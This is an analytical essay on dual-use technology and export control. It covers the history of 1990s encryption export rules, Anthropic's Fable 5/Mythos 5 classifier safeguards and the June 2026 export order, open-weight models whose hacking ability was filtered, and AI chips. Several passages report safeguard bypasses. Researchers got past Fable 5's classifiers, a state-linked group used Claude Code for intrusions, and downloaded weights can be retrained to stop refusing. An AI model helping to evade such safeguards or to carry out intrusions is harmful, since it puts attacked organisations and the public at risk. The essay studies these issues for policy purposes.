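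Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control military AI by treaty will face insurmountable problems. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike from outside, so inspectors would need access to their inner workings. They also expect AI to become part of so many weapons and products that governments would refuse this access.

This argument is plausible but goes beyond the paper's data. The paper calls AI an enabling technology, which is one of the categories it excluded, and the closest case in its sample is probably cyber weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also finds that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but it applies the same two measures, so it is not independent support.

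Other work raises the same doubts about inspection. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the difficulty of verification was a dominant theme. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Researchers can partly examine how a neural network works, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

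In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe advised governments to regulate what countries do with a technology instead of what they own. In April 2022, for example, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and dozens of countries have since made similar promises. Radar can detect the debris from such a test, so nobody needs to inspect a spacecraft. The disadvantage of this approach, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that others can respond only after the damage is done.

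Another answer is to make military systems easier to recognise. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), who works at OpenAI, argues that the distinguishability of AI varies by stage of development. He rates it as very low for algorithms, low for training data and somewhat higher for computing power. Distinguishability falls as models become more general, but it is high for military hardware. For instance, if a missile defence system can stop only shorter-range missiles, other countries can infer something about its purpose, whatever software it runs.

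Hickey therefore prefers limits on particular weapon platforms to limits on the models themselves. The paper also suggests agreed red lines, such as a ban on models that can copy themselves. It suggests that governments test each other's models under a digital version of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another. Hickey concedes that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was using, because its owner could easily change the software.

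Vaynman and Volpe have since moved towards this position. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they still place AI in the dead zone but propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies. Its members would agree on standards that make military AI recognisable, such as verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or special safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts or to keep access to valuable markets.

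Integration could be reduced too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping AI data centres apart from other computing and away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets. It rates both measures as highly feasible within one or two years.

Governments have changed weapon designs to help verification before. In the early 1980s, the US Air Force added curved fairings to the wings of B-52 bombers that carried cruise missiles so that Soviet satellites could count them under SALT II, even though the agreement never formally came into force. However, a fairing is much harder to swap than software, and adding it placed little burden on the air force. Missile and space launcher designs diverged because each became better at its own job. With AI, armed forces have so far had good reason to stay close to the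 civilian product, as the Pentagon did when it put a version of ChatGPT on its own platform. An AI cartel would have to persuade them to give up some of that convenience.

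## Encryption software

The same encryption program can protect a bank payment or a military order, because it processes both as strings of digits. It scrambles a message using a key, a secret string of ones and zeros, and only someone with the right key can easily unscramble it. Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar transfer is indistinguishable from one good enough to protect a top-secret message.

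Some encryption equipment is recognisably military, such as the devices that identify aircraft to military radar. On an ordinary office computer, however, civilian and military uses of encryption software differ only in the messages people type. Switching from civilian to military use takes no time, and inspectors have no material to weigh or plant to visit.

The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study that the US Congress had requested, pointed out that a floppy disk containing encryption software looks like any other disk. Anyone can copy the software perfectly at little cost, so a single disk taken abroad could supply an unlimited number of users.

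### Why encryption counted as a weapon

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments, and the United States put it on the Munitions List along with weapons. This classification became harder to justify in the 1970s. In 1977, to protect sensitive but unclassified information, the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which came out of work at IBM and used 56-bit keys. Around the same time, academics developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key.

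The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to slow academic research on cryptography. One of its employees warned unofficially that a conference talk by Stanford researchers could break export law, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The university consulted its lawyers, and the talk went ahead. The NSA also hoped that an academic committee would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee suggested only that researchers submit papers voluntarily.

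The government had more success controlling products. The State Department had to approve each export of a munition, and the exporter had to name the final customer, which is difficult for software sold through shops. Officials there could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent product elsewhere, whereas the law required the Commerce Department to consider foreign availability when it controlled dual-use goods.

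### The 40-bit limit

To let some civilian products through, officials distinguished them from military ones by the strength of their encryption. Under a 1992 deal with the software industry, mass-market programs could move to the easier Commerce rules if their keys were 40 bits or shorter. Products built only for banking could use encryption of any strength, because officials wanted to protect the world's financial system.

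Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If the encryption method has no other weakness, an attacker has to guess:

time to try every key = 2ⁿ / guesses per second

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a 40-bit key in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer, which tried about 830,000 keys a second. The table compares that speed with a billion keys a second.

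| Key length | Possible keys | Time at 830,000 guesses a second | Time at a billion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | 1.1 × 10²² years |

An attacker who tries every possible key finds the right one, on average, after trying half of them. Even so, finding a 128-bit key at a billion guesses a second would take hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe.

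Faster computers quickly made the 40-bit limit outdated, and the same can happen to the performance thresholds in export rules for AI chips. But moving from 40 bits to 128 required almost no extra computation from the user and multiplied the attacker's work by 2⁸⁸.

Even 40-bit encryption would have been a nuisance to the NSA if enough people had used it. Interception equipment must select messages for recording within a fraction of a second, so spending 18 minutes decrypting each one is far too slow. 40-bit encryption was therefore stronger than an intelligence agency would have liked, though still too weak to protect companies' secrets. The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

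### Source code in a book and in court

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation.

In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) explained that it would be politically difficult to ban the export of something anyone could find in a library. Readers abroad could scan the pages into a computer, and the publisher chose a typeface that made scanning easier. The government never challenged the book, and prosecutors dropped the investigation in 1996 without giving a reason. By Zimmermann's account, PGP had already become the worldwide standard for encrypted email, partly because the investigation had made it famous.

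Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that the government's rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which condense data into a short code that is very hard to reverse. His program, Snuffle, showed how to build an encryption system around such a function in less than four printed pages of source code. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish the code. At first it said the same about his academic paper on the method. He sued the government in 1995.

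In May 1999 a federal appeals court voted two to one to reject the government's argument that it was controlling what encryption code could do, not the ideas in it. The majority in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, a form of censorship that American courts rarely allow. Officials also had almost unlimited discretion, could delay a decision indefinitely and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

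The opinion described an odd feature of the rules, which exempted printed source code but required a licence for the same text on a floppy disk. The judges took no position on object code, the version of a program that a computer runs.

The ruling did not become a lasting precedent because the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened the export rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. That month, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the constitutional guarantee of free speech protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

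### How the controls ended

In November 1996, the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) moved encryption products from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list, except for those designed or adapted for military use. Strong products generally still needed an export licence, and posting code online where foreigners could reach it counted as an export. An executive order issued the same day, the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), removed the usual duty to consider whether comparable products were available abroad.

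In 1997 and 1998, the government let companies export products with 56-bit keys fairly freely if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would give the authorities a way to obtain users' keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a purpose-built machine that cost under $250,000. Two months later the government relaxed the rules for 56-bit products, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

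In January 2000 the United States largely stopped restricting encryption exports by key length. Companies could export retail products of any strength after a single government review, and programmers who published free source code only had to notify the government. Many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, as did products for protecting large communications networks, the main targets of American interception. The new rules separated civilian from military use mainly by customer and type of product.

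Diffie and Landau attribute this reversal partly to the internet, which created a large demand for encryption and made software harder to stop at a border. Open-source software also made the rules easier to avoid, because a company could export a program without encryption and programmers abroad could add it. Congress was close to loosening the rules itself. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but manufacturers were unlikely to build strong encryption into products they couldn't export.

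### The weak keys that stayed behind

Export rules in the 1990s led engineers to include short-key options, known as export-grade encryption, in the protocol that secures web connections. These options allowed exported software to use the protocol. Many websites still accepted them 15 years after the rules changed.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could exploit browser bugs to make the two fall back on an export-grade key. Export-grade keys were 512-bit public keys, which are much weaker than their length suggests because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possibility. Researchers broke one belonging to the NSA's website for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

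Censys' *The FREAK Attack* reported that 9.6% of secure servers at the million most popular web addresses were initially at risk. Among all secure servers with browser-trusted certificates, the share was 36.7% and later fell to 6.5%. In May 2015 researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar attack that exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century* reports that Logjam affected 8% of popular sites and that a third attack, DROWN, affected 25% in March 2016.

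These figures count exposed sites rather than known attacks. Even so, the people at risk included Americans with modern browsers, whom the export rules were never meant to affect. Nobody could switch off the weak encryption options overnight, as the United States did with the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals in 2000, because the software was already running all over the world.

### What the controls achieved

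The controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, since intelligence officials accepted that they could not prevent it. By that standard, there is a good case that the controls worked for a long time. The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and few foreign companies offered general-purpose software with encryption built in. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, wrote that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

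Critics answered that strong encryption was already available abroad. One industry survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But that count overstates how easily people could protect themselves. Many of the products were separate programs, less convenient than built-in encryption, and when the National Research Council looked at brochures and manuals for some of the foreign ones, it found serious weaknesses, including a British product that accepted a single-character password.

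It is also hard to tell how much of the delay the controls caused. Few people used encryption even in the United States, where selling it was legal at any strength, so a general lack of interest in security probably explains part of the delay.

The controls also reduced security at home, because companies that made about half their sales abroad often found it too expensive to maintain two versions of a product. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States but limited the downloadable version to 40 bits. Most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows with 40-bit encryption as the default worldwide. American customers could replace it with stronger encryption, but many were unlikely to bother.

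Supporters and critics of American export controls on encryption were partly talking about different users. Major powers designed their own encryption, so the controls could not weaken it. The delay in the spread of strong encryption mostly affected companies, private individuals and governments with fewer resources. Some of them were valuable intelligence targets, but most were customers who got worse security. By the mid-1990s the controls were increasingly hard to defend, because people were starting to shop and do business online and a determined foreign user could download PGP.

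### What carries over to AI models

The record of encryption export controls is now cited as a warning in debates about controlling AI. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than those on physical goods. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that a June 2026 order restricting two Anthropic models was hard to sustain while others offered comparable capabilities, which is the old argument about foreign availability.

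The free-speech argument is less certain to apply to model weights. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read. Nobody writes a model's weights, and people can't read them as an argument or a method, so they have more in common with object code, which the judges did not rule on. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. Clear criteria, deadlines and court review would address the faults the judges found in the encryption rules.

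The biggest difference between PGP and a leading AI model is cost. Zimmermann developed PGP without funding, and it ran on a home computer, whereas a leading AI model is expensive to train and run. If its developer keeps the weights private, customers never receive a copy they could pass on. A government therefore has a company to regulate and hardware to control, which it did not have with PGP.

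Much of this advantage disappears when a developer publishes the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Running the largest open-weight models still takes expensive hardware, but the files are as easy to copy as PGP was.

Delay may also be more useful for AI than it was for encryption. A good 128-bit cipher from the 1990s still can't be broken by guessing the key, so one copy could meet a user's needs for decades. An AI model copied today will probably be well behind the best ones within a year or two, and its holder will then need either a copy of a newer model or the chips to train a better one.

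## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one AI model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released one model as two products at the same price. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed, and at first only a small group of organisations that protect computer systems and infrastructure could use it.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, which Anthropic split into two products only after finishing it. They differed in the software that checked users' requests and in who could become a customer, whereas reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium differ in the grade of the material itself.

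### How classifiers redirect requests

When someone sends a request to Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check the exchange for signs of misuse. At launch, Anthropic set them to look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which could pass some of the model's abilities to a competitor. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice.

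According to Anthropic's early figures, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company initially blocked almost all biology queries, so a biologist would have run into the classifiers constantly, while a lawyer drafting contracts might never notice them.

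Classifiers can examine a request but usually can't determine why someone made it. A request to find the weak points in a program could come from its developer or from a thief. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts cybersecurity requests by how likely they are to be harmful. Some are clearly dangerous, such as a request to build a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). Others are ambiguous, such as the request to find weak points. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block both kinds, along with a "safety margin" of requests that were probably harmless.

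A wide margin catches more attackers but also stops many more legitimate users. Suppose one session in 1,000 is malicious, and the classifiers flag 50 sessions, including that one. The other 49 are harmless. Narrowing the margin would spare some of those users but make the classifiers more likely to miss the attacker.

Anthropic can change which biology questions Fable 5 answers without changing the model. For the August 2026 update, its staff rewrote the rules for which biology questions are allowed, used them to produce new training examples and retrained the classifier. In tests, the changes reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results or understand symptoms, but it still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

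The safeguards can also interfere with unrelated work. In September Anthropic released an updated pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again with identical weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

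### One ability with two uses

A test involving adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells, shows most clearly why Anthropic blocks so much biology. Researchers alter the virus's outer shell to make it deliver genes better, but some genetic changes affect whether the shell can assemble at all. In the test, AI models had to predict the effect of such changes. The answers came from unpublished work by Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, so the models could not look them up.

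Anthropic's Mythos models did better at this task than sophisticated protein language models, which are AI systems built for work on proteins, even though Anthropic had not specifically trained its models for it. A gene therapy company could use such predictions to discard bad designs before making them in a laboratory. Someone trying to design a dangerous virus could use the same ability.

The test covers only a small part of what either person would need. Anthropic acknowledged that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and predicting it correctly is still much less than making a working virus. But the test shows why a classifier cannot just look for questions about weapons, since a harmful project could consist largely of questions that a drug company would also ask.

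Medical research raises the same problem. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Manufacturers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Anyone hiding a weapons project can describe it as this kind of work, much as Iraq described Al Hakam as an animal feed plant.

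Blocking these requests also hinders beneficial research. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and nine of the 14 proteins they targeted yielded strong candidates for further work. Scientists outside the company could not use Fable 5 in this way.

### Checking customers instead of questions

Anthropic accommodated legitimate specialists by checking who they were. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies an earlier Mythos model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple and Microsoft, had access by June. These firms could upgrade to Mythos 5, which would answer cybersecurity requests that Fable 5 would not.

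The company planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, so a vetted drug researcher still couldn't use the model for hacking. A developer can pair one set of weights with many such combinations of safeguards.

Anthropic kept this arrangement for the models' November successors. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these are also a single model, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program.

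Anthropic keeps the model's weights and can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, whereas banks that bought strong encryption under the American export rules of the 1990s received their own copies of the software. Anthropic also stores all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. If a verified customer has a dishonest employee or a stolen password, these records might be the main protection.

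### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government restricted both products three days after they became available. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

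Giving a foreigner access counted as an export, as in the case of the Norwegian professor with the electron microscope. That principle was much harder to apply to a product used worldwide. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The administration cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could get past the safeguards and use the models maliciously (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. A senior official also accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in handling such concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

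Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company argued that a narrow flaw should not force the recall of a commercial product, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop leading developers from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

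The company later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could produce the results in the Amazon report. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 would not have denied them these results. The tests are good evidence that the reported flaw did little harm, but weaker evidence about any later flaw. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5 users from the abilities of Mythos 5, so a serious failure would have exposed much more than the same failure in a weaker model.

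The government did not publish the order or name its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main authority over dual-use exports, as the most likely basis. Under this law, officials can privately send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. They had often sent these letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China.

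A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. The order also seems to fit the law only loosely, at least as Just Security describes this power, because the dispute was about hacking, not nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The order remained secret, so outsiders could not check what link the government had drawn to such weapons. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order, told developers to consider whether they now needed ways to establish their users' nationality.

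The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. The government evidently trusted a list of approved customers more than it trusted classifiers that had to handle requests from anyone in the world.

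During those two weeks Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and began drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the draft, severity depends on how much a failure adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attacker must put in and how easily others could discover it. An agreed scale might have settled part of the June dispute, which was largely about whether a minor failure justified a recall.

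The episode also shows how easily people can be cut off from a hosted model. After one letter, users worldwide lost access to Fable 5 on the same day. No government could have cut off access to Philip Zimmermann's encryption program that way.

### Why hosted safeguards don't travel with the weights

Fable 5's classifiers are programs separate from the model's weights, and they run on servers that Anthropic controls or supervises. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model on their own computers can leave the classifier out.

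The developer also cannot close accounts or search 30 days of records. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) notes that the developer is less able to update safeguards once people have copied the files widely.

Safety training changes a model's weights, so a model that has learned to refuse certain requests will still refuse them after someone downloads it. But the new owner can train it further until it stops refusing. According to Forkast, users can also run such models on computers with no outside connection. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

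Testing before publication is therefore especially important. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. Moonshot launched the model on its own servers on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That left at most 11 days in which a worrying result could still have led Moonshot to withhold the weights.

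Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models, but the British institute still warned that open models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute had earlier estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. If that holds, a model with abilities like those of Mythos 5 could become available for anyone to download between October 2026 and January 2027. Restricted access would then give defenders a few months' head start, which is useful if they use it to fix software.

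### Taking hacking ability out of the model

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to limit what the model learns in the first place. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

As post-training increased, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to two sources. The general training data contained material about computer security, and some reinforcement learning exercises, in which a model earns rewards for good results, were security tasks. For the public version, Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

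To measure the effect, it compared the filtered model with a version trained without the removals. Each received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The targets, which included the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), had their usual defences switched on. A model succeeded if, within three attempts, it made the target run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for two other models on the same test.

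| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered and released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered version still scored 48 points higher than Kimi K3, compared with 57 for the unfiltered version, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. The test may understate the effect of filtering, because the unfiltered model was close to the maximum score.

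Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The filtered model met that aim on this test by scoring below an open model from DeepSeek, which the unfiltered model would have outscored. But Maier is right that 81% is a high success rate for software anyone can download.

The limited effect isn't surprising, because exploiting a flaw and repairing it both require understanding how the program works and where it fails. Removing the ability more thoroughly would probably also remove some of the programming skill that makes the model useful. Someone who downloads the model can also restore some of what the developer removed by training it on their own security material. Filtering makes this more expensive, whereas removing a hosted classifier costs them nothing.

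Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as people checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Chinese regulators seem more cautious. In October they proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities, according to Baptista. A general-purpose model like Kimi K3.1 Pro is hard to fit into either category, because it can find vulnerabilities and write exploits but also builds websites and analyses financial documents.

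### What military customers run

Armed forces and intelligence agencies get their models in several ways, and the weights are not always the same as the commercial ones.

Some national security users have versions of civilian models with further training. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that handle classified information. These models refuse less often when given classified material, and they are better at interpreting intelligence documents and at languages that matter to the agencies. Scale AI, an American data company, built Defense Llama by training Meta's open-weight Llama 3 on material that included military doctrine and the law of armed conflict. In both cases the weights differ from the civilian model's, but the changes come late in development and preserve nearly all of the investment in the original model.

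Some government users get the same model as civilians under different rules. The federal agencies that received access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 were using the same underlying model as Fable 5's public customers. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, which allowed them to use the same model weights for military work.

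The Pentagon's custom version of ChatGPT has separate safety controls and data storage, but these alone would not require different weights. A "custom version" can be anything from a retrained model to the ordinary one with different settings, so it is unclear from the name how much the military product differs from the civilian one.

Rules of use can matter a great deal to the customer. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026 over the company's proposed limits on military use of its models. According to Bove, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use them for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The dispute was about permission, and neither side needed to argue that the model would first have to become a different product.

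The developer's permission hardly matters when a model's weights are open. Researchers linked to China's Academy of Military Science adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work despite Meta's ban on military use. The Chinese military has also shown interest in DeepSeek. An army that downloads a model can retrain it in secret or use it unchanged, and outsiders would have little chance of telling which.

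### Is the model an end product or a component?

People don't usually fight with an AI model on its own. Vaynman and Volpe call AI an enabling technology, and on that view it is more like an engine than a tank. AI looks like an extreme case of dual use when a trained model is treated as an end product instead.

Attack drones support this view. Some drones in Ukraine use image recognition to stay on target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. Their developers can start with software that would work equally well for counting cattle. They then need aerial pictures of military vehicles, a processor small enough for the drone to carry, connections from the software to the camera and flight controls, and an explosive. The civilian and military paths separate during this work, well after the basic image recognition exists. A model as large as Fable 5, which runs in a data centre, would be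 little use for steering a small drone that has lost its radio link.

Data can also separate the two paths. A model that summarises intelligence reports does much the same work as one that summarises insurance claims. It becomes valuable to an army when it has access to secret reports and the army's networks, and outsiders can copy the model without getting that access.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) says that AI is harder to govern than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, partly because its civilian and military uses can't be separated. This applies well to the software in drones but poorly to the armed drones themselves. A government could limit armed drones without deciding which image recognition programs are military.

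Cyber operations are different because both the tool and the target are software. Anthropic's Mythos models can look for a target's weak points, write the exploits and move from one computer to another inside a network. A person who assigns these stages of an attack to a model needs no factory or explosive to complete them. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on such tasks with its classifiers set to block, the model made no progress. The classifiers were therefore the main safeguard keeping a general assistant from also being a hacking tool.

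In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code programming tool to attack about 30 organisations. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the model's output sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to build a system around the model, but they relied mostly on standard security tools that anyone could download.

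Some cyber operations still need much more than that. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's centrifuges around 2010, had to manipulate particular industrial controllers without alerting the operators. Its makers reportedly tested it on similar centrifuges first. A model could write much of the code for an operation like this, but it could not supply the test equipment or secret knowledge of the plant.

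Dual use in biology is closer to the level of knowledge. The virus-shell test measured whether a model could make a useful prediction, and Anthropic is more broadly concerned that its models could guide someone through difficult research. The company blocks such advice because it can make up for some missing skill, but the user would still need a laboratory, materials and enough skill to carry out the work.

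| Harmful use | What the model can contribute | What else the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into an ordinary network | Reconnaissance, exploits and many of the later steps | Chips or an account, standard software tools and a target |
| Making a biological weapon | Predictions, designs and advice | A laboratory, materials and practical skill |
| Building a self-guiding attack drone | Image recognition | A drone, sensors, military data, integration and explosives |

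One model can therefore belong to different levels of overlap depending on its use. It is close to an end product in many cyber attacks, a source of knowledge in biology and a component in a physical weapon. The argument over AI and dual use is hard to settle partly because people thinking of drones and people thinking of hacking are describing different relationships between the model and the harm.

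The distinction also affects where a government can intervene. It can ban a type of drone or watch for unusual laboratory equipment, even if the software is freely available. But once someone has a model they can use to attack an ordinary network, the government has fewer options beyond strengthening the target. To intervene earlier, it has to focus on the weights, access to hosted models or the chips that run them.

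## AI chips under export control

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, governments can no longer keep the model from foreign armed forces, but they can still try to withhold the chips that run it. These chips are as hard to sort by use as encryption software. The same processor can render a video game, train an AI model, run a customer service chatbot or search photographs from a spy plane. Whether the use is civilian or military depends only on the software the owner chooses to run, so switching between them takes very little time and leaves no mark on the chip.

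Graphics processors have many uses because they contain thousands of small units that do simple arithmetic in parallel. Designers built them this way because a game has to calculate the colours of millions of pixels dozens of times a second. Training a neural network also consists mostly of multiplications and additions that a computer can do in parallel. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, began by making graphics cards for games.

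### A supercomputer built from PlayStations

In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory finished a supercomputer called the Condor Cluster, which contained 1,716 Sony PlayStation 3 game consoles. *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (Graham, 2010) reported that it cost $2 million, while the cheapest comparable machines cost $50 million to $80 million. The cluster could do about 500 trillion calculations a second, making it roughly the 35th-fastest computer in the world.

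The laboratory used Condor to analyse spy-plane imagery and large amounts of text, then opened it to university researchers in fields such as astrophysics, according to Government Technology's *PlayStation 3 Clusters Providing Low-Cost Supercomputing to Universities*. In one project, the machine read 20 pages a second and filled in missing characters.

Condor was cheap because Sony sold tens of millions of consoles, which spread the cost of designing the processor over far more buyers than any military computer has. But the Air Force depended on Sony's decisions. In April 2010 a Sony software update removed the option to install another operating system, which the cluster needed, so broken consoles became harder to replace.

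In 2000 Japan restricted exports of the PlayStation 2 game console because officials thought its image processing could help guide missiles.

### How the rules measure a chip

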